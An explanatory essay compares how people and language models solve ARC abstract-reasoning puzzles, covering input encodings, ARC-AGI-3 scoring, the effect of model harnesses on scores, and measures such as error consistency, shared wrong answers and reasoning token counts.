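Stevenson and colleagues' study followed a dispute over earlier GPT models, which had solved letter-string problems in the normal alphabet but did worse when researchers shuffled the letters or used symbols. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied in 2024 that such results were compatible with analogical reasoning. According to Stevenson and colleagues, GPT-4 could solve the problems in new alphabets if it wrote and ran code to number the letters and find the previous or next one. This suggests that the model's main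 obstacle was keeping track of positions in each new alphabet.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) asked GPT models for the next or previous letter or symbol in each invented alphabet, and the models generally answered accurately. This is evidence that the models knew what "next" meant in those alphabets. It is weaker evidence that they could find the right symbol during an analogy, especially one that requires moving two places. Stevenson and colleagues found that models were worse at two-place moves even when asked about them directly.

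Stevenson and colleagues also object that writing code is very different from how children solve these problems. That is a good argument against shared reasoning, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 failed to find the relation, since the model still had to work out what the code should compute. The code does make the test easier in one important way, by numbering the symbols so that @ % becomes the familiar sequence 2 3. Telling the model only that ! follows %, as in the third task above, would remove the need to search the list but leave the symbols unfamiliar.

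## Giving people and models comparable conditions

GPT-4 did better on letter problems in unfamiliar alphabets when it could number the symbols. With ARC tasks, researchers usually number the colours for the model. A person looks at coloured squares and draws the answer with a mouse, while a model reads and writes rows of digits. Instructions, time limits, tools and memory usually differ too, so a gap between two scores may come from the conditions rather than the solvers.

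### What digits add and what they hide

Integer encoding replaces each cell with a digit for its colour. In ARC's usual code, 0 is black, 2 is red and 3 is green. Here is a 5×5 grid with a red bar and a green square, where dashes stand for black cells.

| Row | What a person sees | What a model reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | –, red, –, –, – | 02000 |
| 2 | –, red, –, green, green | 02033 |
| 3 | –, red, –, green, green | 02033 |
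| 4 | –, red, –, –, – | 02000 |
| 5 | –, –, –, –, – | 00000 |

A person sees the two shapes in a grid five cells wide straight away. A model receives the grid as a single string of text, in which each cell comes six characters after the one above it (five digits and a line break), or 31 characters after it if the grid is 30 cells wide. Cells that are side by side in the grid stay together, so a horizontal bar is easier to find in the text than a vertical one. Only a line break separates the last cell of one row from the first cell of the next, although they are at opposite edges of the grid. The leading models have learned to cope with this, as their ARC-AGI-2 scores show, but a weaker model may miss a shape that a young child would see.

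Digits also carry information that colours don't, because they can be ordered and added. When red is coded as 2 and green as 3, green is larger than red, and the two add up to 5, the code for grey. A solver who reads digits can therefore consider rules such as "keep the smallest number", which are unlikely to occur to someone looking at colours. Claude Sonnet 4's rule about the second-smallest number on ConceptARC was of this kind, and the arithmetic errors on KidsARC may have been too. Positions also become exact, so a model can compare two rows character by character, while a person judging a 30×30 grid by eye can easily miscount.

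Researchers could measure these effects by giving a model the same task several times, encoded differently each time. If its answers change when red becomes 7 and green becomes 1, it was probably using the numerical values. If it does worse when every grid is turned on its side, it was probably relying on the order of the text. Using images instead of digits would remove both problems but add another, because the model could then fail by misreading the image. The models that Beger and colleagues tested did much worse on ConceptARC with images than with text.

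### Instructions, budgets and tools

H-ARC's practice task and quiz let people who misunderstood the controls correct their mistake before the test began. A model usually gets only a written prompt, perhaps with one solved example. If it misreads the format, it fails or, as in KidsARC, is left out of the results.

People and models also produce their answers differently, and this affects scores because a single wrong cell fails the task. A person can copy the test grid and change a few cells, but a model has to write 900 digits to answer with a 30×30 grid. If each digit had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the whole grid would be right only 41% of the time. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the helper buttons in the human editor as conveniences that give no information about the solution. They don't help a person find the rule, but they do make a correct answer easier to enter.

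Extra attempts are comparable only if people and models both find out that their first answer was wrong. Limits on effort are harder to match, because there is no way to convert minutes of human work into model tokens. Stevenson and colleagues allowed their models ten tokens per answer, while a reasoning model may write many thousands on a single puzzle.

By default, ARC Prize tests models without tools such as code execution. Other developers build systems that give a model much more support. Chollet and colleagues called one such method, the refinement loop, the defining theme of 2025. Software prompts the model for a solution, tests it and returns the result so that the model can improve it. The loop can automatically check a proposed rule against every demonstration. H-ARC's participants had to do this by eye, and an automatic check would probably have caught many of their wrong rules.

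### Firestone's and Cowley's recommendations

Firestone recommended three ways to make comparisons fairer: put human limits on machines, put machine limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. An image classifier, for example, may react to faint noise that people can't see, so researchers can blur its input to match human vision. A classifier also has to choose one of its fixed labels even when an image is meaningless, while a person can say that it looks like nothing. When people had to choose from the same labels, they often picked the one the machine had picked. Teaching a chimpanzee sign language is an example of the third approach.

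In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) recommended that researchers design the human test around known differences between human and machine cognition, match the trials that people and algorithms receive, and follow good practice in psychology. Good practice includes ethical review and collecting extra data, such as participants' own accounts of the task. H-ARC met the recommendation on extra data well by collecting written rules. KidsARC matched conditions less well, because only the people could learn from one item to the next.

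These recommendations can conflict, because identical conditions can put one side at a disadvantage and adapting them can change what the test measures. If people had to solve ARC from rows of digits, most would do badly, and the result would mainly show how hard digits are to read. A model given pictures may be at a similar disadvantage. But if people get colours and models get digits, the models may solve the task by arithmetic, in which case it is no longer clearly a test of visual analogy.

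Researchers should give a model the format it handles best if they want to find out whether it can solve the tasks at all. If they want to know whether it solves them as people do, they should also remove shortcuts available only to people or only to the model. Assigning digits to colours at random for each task would remove most of the advantage of doing arithmetic on the digits, while keeping the tasks in text the model can read.

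### ARC-AGI-3 and its human study

ARC Prize tried to give people and models the same conditions in ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026. The test has 135 small games on a 64×64 grid with 16 colours. At each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though many games allow only some of these. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize published 25 games, which have 183 levels in total according to *Schema* (2026). It uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models and keeps another 55 for competitions.

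People and models both learn which actions are available, and neither learns that the games come from ARC Prize. The models' prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." However, people and models receive the games in different forms. A person sees coloured pictures and clicks with a mouse, while a model reads 4,096 colour codes for each frame and clicks by typing two numbers from 0 to 63, as ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Agent* explains.

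ARC Prize says its human study tested 458 people, but the technical paper on *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. No participant saw the same game twice. Staff asked participants to stop after 20 minutes on a game and cut them off at 30. People got through about nine games in a 90-minute session. ARC Prize counted an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions, and left out sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort. Both rules probably raised the success rate, whereas the five-second threshold on ARC-AGI-2 probably lowered it.

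ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two people finished every level of each game. Like the human score on ARC-AGI-2, this is a score for the panel as a whole. The published data for the 25 public games show how much individual results varied.

| Public game | Players | Finished every level |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
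| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 games | 342 | 145 |

Players finished 42% of the games they tried, and in 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. Many of those who didn't finish still completed most of the levels. On bp35, for instance, the ten best players all completed at least six of the nine levels.

### How the score compares actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a model needs compared with people. For a level that people typically complete in *h* actions and the model completes in *a* actions, the score is

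(*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 115%

A model that takes twice as many actions as people on a level therefore scores 25% for it, and a model that never completes the level scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average of the level scores in which level 1 counts once, level 2 counts twice and so on, because the first levels are easy and a player may complete them by luck. The following invented game has four levels.

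| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 115% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 4 |

The game score is (115 + 200 + 75 + 0) ÷ 10, or 39%. ARC Prize also limits the score to the weighted share of levels completed. This model completed levels 1 to 3, so it could not have scored more than 60% however efficiently it played. The final result is the average game score.

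The human baseline *h* comes only from people who completed the level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* ranks them by number of actions and uses the middle player's count, or the higher of the middle two. If only two of 14 players complete a level, the higher of their counts sets the baseline and the other 12 players have no effect on it. A score of 100% therefore means that a model was about as efficient as a typical successful player. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

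In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 objected that ARC Prize had designed its measures to guarantee high human scores and punish anything below them. The criticism is fair about the 100% human figure, since ARC Prize removed games that too few people could finish and the baseline ignores people who failed. The squared formula also penalises uneven play. Someone who takes half the baseline number of actions on half the levels, and twice the baseline on the rest, would score only about 70% if all levels had equal weight. But momom2 overstated the problem by calling the score close to a binary measure of whether a model matches the best human, because models have scored almost everywhere between 0% and 100%, and the baseline is now the median successful player.

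ARC Prize also limits the number of actions a model can take, whereas people had a time limit but no limit on actions. It stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. By then the model could earn at most 4% for that level, and ARC Prize considers the loss negligible. However, a stopped model can't go on to later levels, which carry more weight.

### Two settings that tripled a score

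In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI found this puzzling because the model had already solved open problems in mathematics. The company looked for the cause in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning but kept its earlier moves and the short notes it had written beside them. The harness also removed the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. Even at one character per cell, that is only enough for about 42 frames. People need about 50 actions to finish one level of the public game vc33, so a model that played just as efficiently would have lost its first observations before it finished the level.

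OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retained the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting off the start. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than an official score suggested, but the settings plausibly explain the gain because the model no longer had to work out the game again at every turn.

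The finding also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had an AI coding agent compare the two models' written reasoning from 160 runs with a correct strategy for each game. This analysis found three kinds of error, which The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presented as weaknesses of the models. Some may well be real weaknesses, but a model that loses its earlier reasoning can look as though it can't learn from experience. To tell which errors came from lost reasoning, ARC Prize would have to repeat the analysis on runs in which the models kept it.

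### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserved the model's reasoning between requests and used compaction. The results are for the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
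|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

With the standard harness, Astra did much better when it reasoned for longer. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered, and the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none" (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). This pattern would make sense if much of the extra reasoning in the standard harness went into recovering what the model had already worked out. The best run with the adapter cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

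Constantin pointed out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, so the article's title overstates the harness's effect. Similar settings had raised the older model's score only to 38.3%, though that was on the public games.

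The choice of harness can also change which model ranks first. Faisal takes the standard scores below, and the adapter scores for OpenAI's and Google's models, from the results ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026. Claude's higher score comes from the results table ARC Prize published in November, which does not list the harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Higher published score |
|---|---|---|
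| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude leads with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall. Even with the standard harness, all three models score above OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average human tester, though Gemini only narrowly. This comparison is rough because the human estimate comes from the public games and the model scores come from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. The launch paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, while the current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

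### Does a harness remove a handicap or supply an ability?

ARC Prize originally planned to use no special harness for its official scores because it argued that a truly general system should not need outside help with a new task. People who walk into the test centre manage without a strategy guide or external tools. To show that a harness can give too much help, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had recorded.

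Less extreme harnesses can also contain part of the solution. Researchers at Duke University built one that let a model run code to search its record of past moves. With this harness, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses work on the games their designers have seen and don't carry over to others. That may be right, but the harness may instead have failed on bp35 because the game is much harder. Only two of 14 human players finished bp35, compared with six of 12 for tr87.

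The 97.1% result shows that the model could do well from text when it had code to help. ARC Prize also took it as proof that reading the grids was not what held the models back, but the text format may still hurt performance without code, because a program can find shapes and count cells that the model might misread.

The opposing argument is that the standard harness gives models a handicap that no human participant had. An equivalent test for people would make them forget everything after each key press except their last few moves and whatever they had written down, and nobody would consider that a fair measure of how well people learn a game. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings as fair if they are open to all customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that companies would then use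 different settings, but considered this acceptable if they reported the settings and the cost.

Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games help separate the two effects. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report the highest in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan.

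| What the harness did for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Kept the model's reasoning and summarised long histories | 38.3% |
| Also had it write, test and plan with a program of the game | 95.4% |

The rise from 13.3% to 38.3% is hard to attribute to outside help, since the model only kept reasoning it had already produced. The 95.4% score, however, reflects the model and harness together. The model still had to discover the rules of each game, but Zeng and colleagues gave it a method for doing so and the means to check its work. When a game scored below 80, they also reran it with more reasoning and kept the higher score, while people had only one attempt.

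The standard harness also tests a model's ability to keep notes. A model that understands a game but can't write down what it has learned would be of limited use in work that lasts for weeks. ARC Prize now reports and labels results from both harnesses. The adapter is the closer match for a comparison with people, because people keep their train of thought from one move to the next. However, outsiders studying how a model reasons can't read the reasoning the adapter preserves, as they can the notes in the standard harness.

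### Why equal efficiency is not equal reasoning

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, again counting only people who completed the level. This is good evidence that Astra learns these games in very few moves, but it doesn't show that Astra learns them as people do.

An action count leaves out everything that happens between actions. Suppose two players each cross a maze in ten moves. One sees a gap in the wall and heads for it, while the other mentally tries every route before moving. They get the same score. ARC Prize does not count reasoning steps or tool calls as actions, so a model can do a great deal of this uncounted work. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while a participant's attendance fee works out at about $14 per game. Cost is only a crude guide to the amount of thinking, but it shows how much models and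 people can differ in resources that the score does not measure.

People and models also had different reasons to save actions. ARC Prize paid people a bonus for each game they finished, and their time was limited. Pressing a key takes a fraction of a second, so trying something to see what happens is often quicker than working it out. Some participants restarted levels to find a shorter solution, but they earned nothing extra for it. If participants had been paid for using fewer actions, they would probably have thought for longer and moved less, which would have made the baseline harder to beat.

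Matching action counts would not be strong evidence of a shared method either, because the game determines the shortest solution. Any two solvers who understand the rules well will take similar routes once they know where to go. Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of the levels, whereas a typical successful person would do so on about half. Its efficiency is therefore evidence that it behaves differently from people, perhaps because it explores less or plans further ahead.

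Astra's written reasoning shows its method more directly. ARC Prize observed that the model described the games as sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track objects and plan its moves. People may do something similar in words or pictures, or they may rely on a feel for the game that they could not easily write down. The human dataset records their moves but not their thoughts, so it can't be used to compare their reasoning with the model's notes.

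## Comparing mistakes and steps toward a solution

An ARC task has one accepted answer and an enormous number of wrong ones. Two solvers who both get it right may have little else in common, but two who produce the same wrong grid have probably misread the task in a similar way. Researchers therefore compare which tasks people and models fail, which wrong answers they give and, where records exist, the steps they took.

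### Failing the same tasks

A person and a model who each solve 80 of 100 tasks may fail different ones, and even unrelated solvers will fail some of the same tasks by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that allows for this. They first work out how often two unrelated solvers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would get the same result, meaning that both succeed or both fail:

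expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

They then compare this with how often the solvers really did get the same result, using a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For two solvers with 80% accuracy, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The table shows how kappa depends on the number of failures they share.

| Tasks both fail | Tasks with the same result | Kappa |
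|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 12 | 84 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give a way to interpret these values. When two solvers are equally accurate, we would expect a kappa of 0.5 if one copied the other's successes and failures on half the tasks and was independent on the rest.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and neural networks that sorted pictures into 16 categories. In one experiment, each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.33, while ResNet-50, a standard network, had a kappa of only 0.07 with people. A network designed to resemble the primate visual system had no higher kappa with people, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.71.

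The model's kappa of 0.07 should be compared with the human figure of 0.33 rather than with a perfect score of 1, which people don't come close to. A model that scored 0.33 would agree with people as well as they agree with each other.

Geirhos and colleagues consider consistent errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for two solvers to share a strategy. Two sorting programs, for example, can always produce the same list by different steps. Calling consistent errors necessary also needs some care with ARC, because two people who use the same method and fail only through slips of the mouse will fail on different tasks and have a kappa near zero.

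### The limit near a perfect score

Kappa is of little use when one solver hardly ever fails. Suppose a person solves 64% of 400 tasks and a model solves 98.5%, so the person fails 144 and the model fails six. The most they can agree is if the person also fails all six of the model's tasks. They then get the same result on 262 tasks, or 65.5%. The expected agreement is

0.64 × 0.985 + 0.36 × 0.015 ≈ 0.636

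and kappa is (0.655 − 0.636) ÷ (1 − 0.636), or about 0.05. If the person solved all six instead, kappa would be about −0.03. Every possible result lies between these two values, so a kappa near zero would not be evidence that the model reasons differently from the person.

In this case, the raw overlap is more informative than kappa. If the failures were unrelated, the chance that the person also failed all six tasks the model failed would be 0.36⁶, or about 0.2%. A perfect overlap would be good evidence of a connection, even though a kappa of 0.05 looks like almost none. But six tasks are very few, and some may have faulty answers. If the model failed nothing, kappa would be zero whatever the person did.

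Klein and colleagues recommend using items that people solve about half the time, because kappa then equals the share of copied results whatever the model's accuracy. This makes kappa easier to interpret, but a difference in accuracy still limits how high it can be. If a person scores 50% and a model scores 98.5%, kappa cannot exceed 0.03. Kappa estimates are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 items, the size of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set.

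Harder items would give the model more failures to compare. In *A2RBench*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) had language models invent rules, write them as programs and generate tasks at three levels of difficulty. On a sample of these tasks, people scored 68.5% and the best model tested scored 39.8%. With those accuracies, kappa could reach about 0.47, a wide enough range to detect agreement. However, making tasks harder can change what they test. One *A2RBench* rule reorders a sequence by modular arithmetic, which is far from the core knowledge ARC is meant to draw on.

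A researcher can also replace "solved" and "failed" with a graded measure of difficulty, such as the share of people who solve each task and the share of a model's repeated runs that succeed. This helps when a model solves a task in nine runs out of ten, but not when it succeeds every time. Response times still vary when a solver gets every task right, so they could show which tasks were harder.

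### Do people and models find the same tasks hard?

H-ARC can't provide a kappa for pairs of people, because each participant had only about five tasks and most pairs had none in common. In their 2026 reanalysis, LeGris and colleagues instead used graded difficulty, comparing models' success rate on each task with that of H-ARC's participants. They ran two open reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ten times on each of the 400 training tasks, with GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort.

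The rank correlations between people and the models were only 0.30 to 0.34. Between models they were 0.49 to 0.82, although half of the model pairs compare GPT-OSS-120B with itself at a different level of effort.

To judge the first figure, we need to know how well one group of people would predict another. Across H-ARC's training tasks, the standard deviation of first-attempt success was 24.8 points, or about 21.2 without the luck of small samples. The share of the variance that is not luck is

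0.212² ÷ 0.248² ≈ 0.73

so two separate groups of 12 people should have success rates that correlate at about 0.73. The models' correlations with people are less than half of that, and noise in the human data can't account for the gap.

The result is good evidence that different tasks were hard for these models, but the reason may be the input format, since GPT-OSS-120B accepts only text. Researchers could check this by giving the tasks to both people and models as pictures.

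### CogARC's tasks and records

Researchers at Boston University built CogARC to study how people solve these puzzles, including the mistakes they make along the way. Ahn and colleagues chose 75 tasks from the ARC training set in which the input and output grids have the same size. This removes mistakes about the answer's dimensions, which made up over a quarter of wrong answers in H-ARC. Each person worked on up to 75 tasks, so researchers can compare the same people across many tasks.

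With three attempts per task, the 40 supervised participants solved about 90% of tasks and the 220 online participants about 80%. The supervised group's advantage seems to have come from later attempts, since on the first attempt 69% of the supervised group and 74% of the online group solved the median task.

In the online experiment, the demonstrations and the answer grid were on separate screens. Participants could switch between them at any time, and the software recorded each switch, edit and submission to the millisecond. These logs show when someone went back to the demonstrations, which researchers can't see when everything is on one screen.

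Ahn and colleagues gave each participant a difficulty score for each task, from 1 for success on the first attempt to 4 for failure on all three. They also measured deliberation time, the delay between seeing a task and making the first edit, which had a median of 25 seconds online. Across the 75 tasks, average difficulty and deliberation time had a correlation of 0.69, so people usually took longer to begin the tasks they found harder. Difficulty had almost no correlation with grid size (0.05) or with how directly people drew their answer once they had started (−0.01), which suggests that the hard part was finding the rule.

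As people sped up over a session, their difficulty score rose by an average of 0.005 per task, or about 0.4 over the whole set. Those who sped up most did not clearly lose the most accuracy, so haste alone doesn't explain the decline.

Such changes can distort a comparison of errors. In the supervised experiment, everyone did the tasks in the same order, so tiredness could have made people fail the same late tasks and appear more alike than they were. Ahn and colleagues avoided this problem in the online experiment by randomising the order. A model that starts each task afresh doesn't tire, so some human errors late in a session may have no equivalent in the model.

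### How similar are two people's edits?

To compare how people drew their answers, Ahn and colleagues listed each person's edits by position and colour, and calculated the Jaccard similarity of each pair of lists. Jaccard similarity is the number of edits that appear in both lists divided by the total number of distinct edits across the two.

Suppose Ana colours the top left cell red, the top middle cell red and the centre cell blue. Ben makes the same two red edits but colours the centre green. They share two of the four distinct edits, so their similarity is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if Ben had started with the centre, because the measure does not depend on order.

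Difficulty and average similarity had a correlation of −0.83 across tasks, and Ahn and colleagues concluded that people's approaches vary more on harder tasks. But much of this correlation may reflect accuracy. If 90% of people submit the correct grid, both people in 81% of pairs will finish with that grid, and they will usually have made many of the same edits. If only 40% submit it, this falls to 16% of pairs, though others may share a wrong answer. People's approaches could therefore be equally varied on both tasks and still look more alike on the easier one.

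Researchers could correct for this by comparing only pairs who submitted the same grid. They could also compare the order of edits, since people who fill in one shape at a time may be thinking about the grid differently from those who work row by row.

### When people make the same mistake

Ahn and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a shared error if at least five people submitted the same grid on their first attempt, and they kept up to three such errors per task. Five is a low threshold, because about 170 people tried each task online, but in a large grid five people are very unlikely to produce the same wrong answer by chance. The definition doesn't exclude unchanged copies of the test grid, which people might submit for reasons unrelated to any rule.

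In one task, the rule was to turn every connected group of fewer than three cells green. People commonly made one of two mistakes, recolouring only the blue groups or both the blue and grey ones. Both mistakes make sense if people thought colour decided which groups to change and didn't notice that size mattered. Most people who made these errors drew their answers as directly as others drew the correct one, which suggests they were confidently applying a wrong rule.

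Another task asked people to complete a pinwheel by adding a red part. Only 54 people got it right on the first attempt, while 71 gave one of three common wrong answers. *What common error patterns can tell us about human problem solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2024) had described these errors earlier. People attached the red part in the wrong place, mirrored it instead of rotating it, or drew the right shape in the wrong colour. Those who made the colour error were more likely to solve the task eventually, perhaps because they already understood the shape and had only the colour to fix.

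The pinwheel records also show that people reached the same wrong answer by quite different routes, and that some started again and repeated the mistake. A shared error in the final grid is therefore good evidence that people ended up with similar rules, but weaker evidence that they found them in the same way.

To interpret how often a model's wrong answers match people's, researchers also need to know how often people's wrong answers match each other. If 100 people attempt a task, 50 might solve it, 30 might get it wrong by mirroring the pattern, and 20 might each give a different wrong answer. Two randomly chosen people who failed would have given the same answer only about 36% of the time. A model that mirrors the pattern would match 60% of the people who failed, so it would agree with them more often than they agree with each other. This would show that the model makes a typical human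 error. To find out whether it makes the same variety of errors, researchers would have to run it many times and compare all its answers with people's answers.

### Comparing the rules behind wrong answers

The 2026 reanalysis of H-ARC also compared people's and models' wrong answers on the same tasks. The researchers edited a correct program until it produced the model's wrong grid, as they had done for people's wrong answers. They succeeded for 52% to 63% of the model errors they tried to reproduce, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

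In one task, the rule was to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red instead, which works for the first two demonstrations but fails on the third. About 21% of the human errors that the researchers could reconstruct came from rules like this, which fitted only some of the demonstrations.

LeGris and colleagues found several similarities between people and models. Both tended to make mistakes that matched programs shorter than the correct one, even after the researchers allowed for how their editing method shortens programs. Both also often chose the wrong feature, such as position instead of how common a shape is. Choosing the wrong feature accounted for 45% of people's reconstructed errors on the training tasks. The figures for models come from 56 tasks on which people and every version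 of the models made mistakes.

| Model | Accuracy on all training tasks | How much shorter the wrong rules were | Errors from choosing the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3% | 42.6% |

LeGris and colleagues suggest that people and models both settle for a rule that seems good enough when a full search would take too much effort. The results for GPT-OSS-120B fit this idea, since its wrong rules became simpler when it had less room to reason. But almost any solver that stops searching early would produce rules that are too simple. The similarity is therefore evidence that people and models both have limits, but much weaker evidence about how either one searches.

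The method was also better at finding simple rules. It could replace or remove lines of a program but not add any, so it would probably miss a rule more complicated than the correct one. Language models from a single family proposed the edits and sorted the errors into types. In a test on 148 errors of known type, the whole procedure named the right type at most 76% of the time.

Human and model errors also differed. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell them apart by the operations in the reconstructed programs. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Extra arithmetic appeared in about 5% of human errors but 10% to 16% of model errors, as we might expect from solvers that read digits. People more often left out a single drawing or colouring step.

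The classifiers did little better than guessing at telling human errors from those of Qwen3.5-27B or of GPT-OSS-120B at high effort. This could mean that stronger models make more human-like errors, or that the classifiers missed the differences. They only counted operations, so they could easily miss a difference in how the operations were combined, and they had fewer errors from the stronger models to learn from. Task difficulty for these models still correlated only weakly with task difficulty for people.

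### Models built to make human errors

Another way to study human mistakes is to build a model that makes them. *A Neurosymbolic Model of Human Reasoning on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (LeGris, Lake and Gureckis, 2025) starts from the idea that people's reasoning is more approximate than an exact search for a program. The model alternates between applying symbolic operations, such as rotating a shape, and using a neural network to fill in the rest of a pattern by statistical guesswork. It draws on earlier work on program sketches, which are programs with some parts left blank.

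A solver of this kind could infer part of a rule and still produce a complete grid. On the pinwheel task, it might infer that a red part is missing but only guess at its orientation. An exact program search does not produce partly correct answers as naturally. LeGris and colleagues evaluated their model against the human errors in H-ARC, which is a suitable test because a model of human reasoning should fail where people fail. The published abstract gives no figures for the model's performance. It would be convincing if the model predicted people's wrong answers on tasks that weren't used to build it, and did so better than an exact search with a few random errors added.

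In *From Priors to Predictions*, Do, Ahn and colleagues (2025) reproduced particular human errors on CogARC with a graph neural network, which treats parts of a grid as points and learns from the connections between them. For the task about small groups of cells, they gave the network the colour and size of each group, and it learned the correct rule from four demonstrations. When they removed the sizes, it always failed to learn the rule and often made the same two mistakes as people.

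This shows that ignoring size is enough to produce those errors, but not that people ignored it, because other causes could lead to the same grids. For the pinwheel, Do and colleagues searched for connections that would make the network produce a chosen human answer. The network mirrored the pattern when only neighbouring cells were connected, and rotated it correctly when every cell was connected to every other. Because the search was aimed at the human answer, finding a match is weaker evidence than predicting one. They present the network as a tool for testing ideas about people, and say that it is not meant to reason as people do.

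### Thinking time and token counts

Language models don't pause before their first edit, so researchers often use the number of tokens a model writes while reasoning as the counterpart to human thinking time. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) summarise the best-known result, from de Varda and colleagues (2025). Across seven kinds of reasoning problem, the average length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on each kind had a correlation of 0.97 with the average time people took. Among problems of the same kind, the correlation averaged 0.57. According to MIT News, ARC puzzles took people the most time and models the most tokens.

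The 0.57 is better evidence than the 0.97 because it compares problems of the same kind. The 0.97 rests on seven averages for very different problems, and almost any measure of length or complexity would put a short sum at one end and an ARC puzzle at the other. Even among problems of the same kind, longer ones take people longer to read and may give a model more to write about. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), item length correlated at 0.67 with people's response times, so the researchers removed its effect before comparing people with models. At least one model, GPT-OSS-120B, still had a clear relationship with human times.

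This correction is especially important for ARC because a model that copies out a 20×20 grid while reasoning has to write 400 digits, whereas a person only has to look at the grid again. In CogARC, grid size had almost nothing to do with how difficult people found a task, but it could have a large effect on a model's token count.

Critics of the 2025 study also objected that models write long passages about trivial problems and that their written reasoning may not reflect how they reach an answer. Hu and Wang replied with finer comparisons in arithmetic. Two GPT-OSS models wrote more for harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons, and for both people and the larger model, carrying a digit mattered more when sums were in numerals than when they were in words. These results make it unlikely that the length of the reasoning is just a writing habit. Hu and Wang left out ARC on the grounds that it depends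 on visual and spatial knowledge, so their results may not apply to it.

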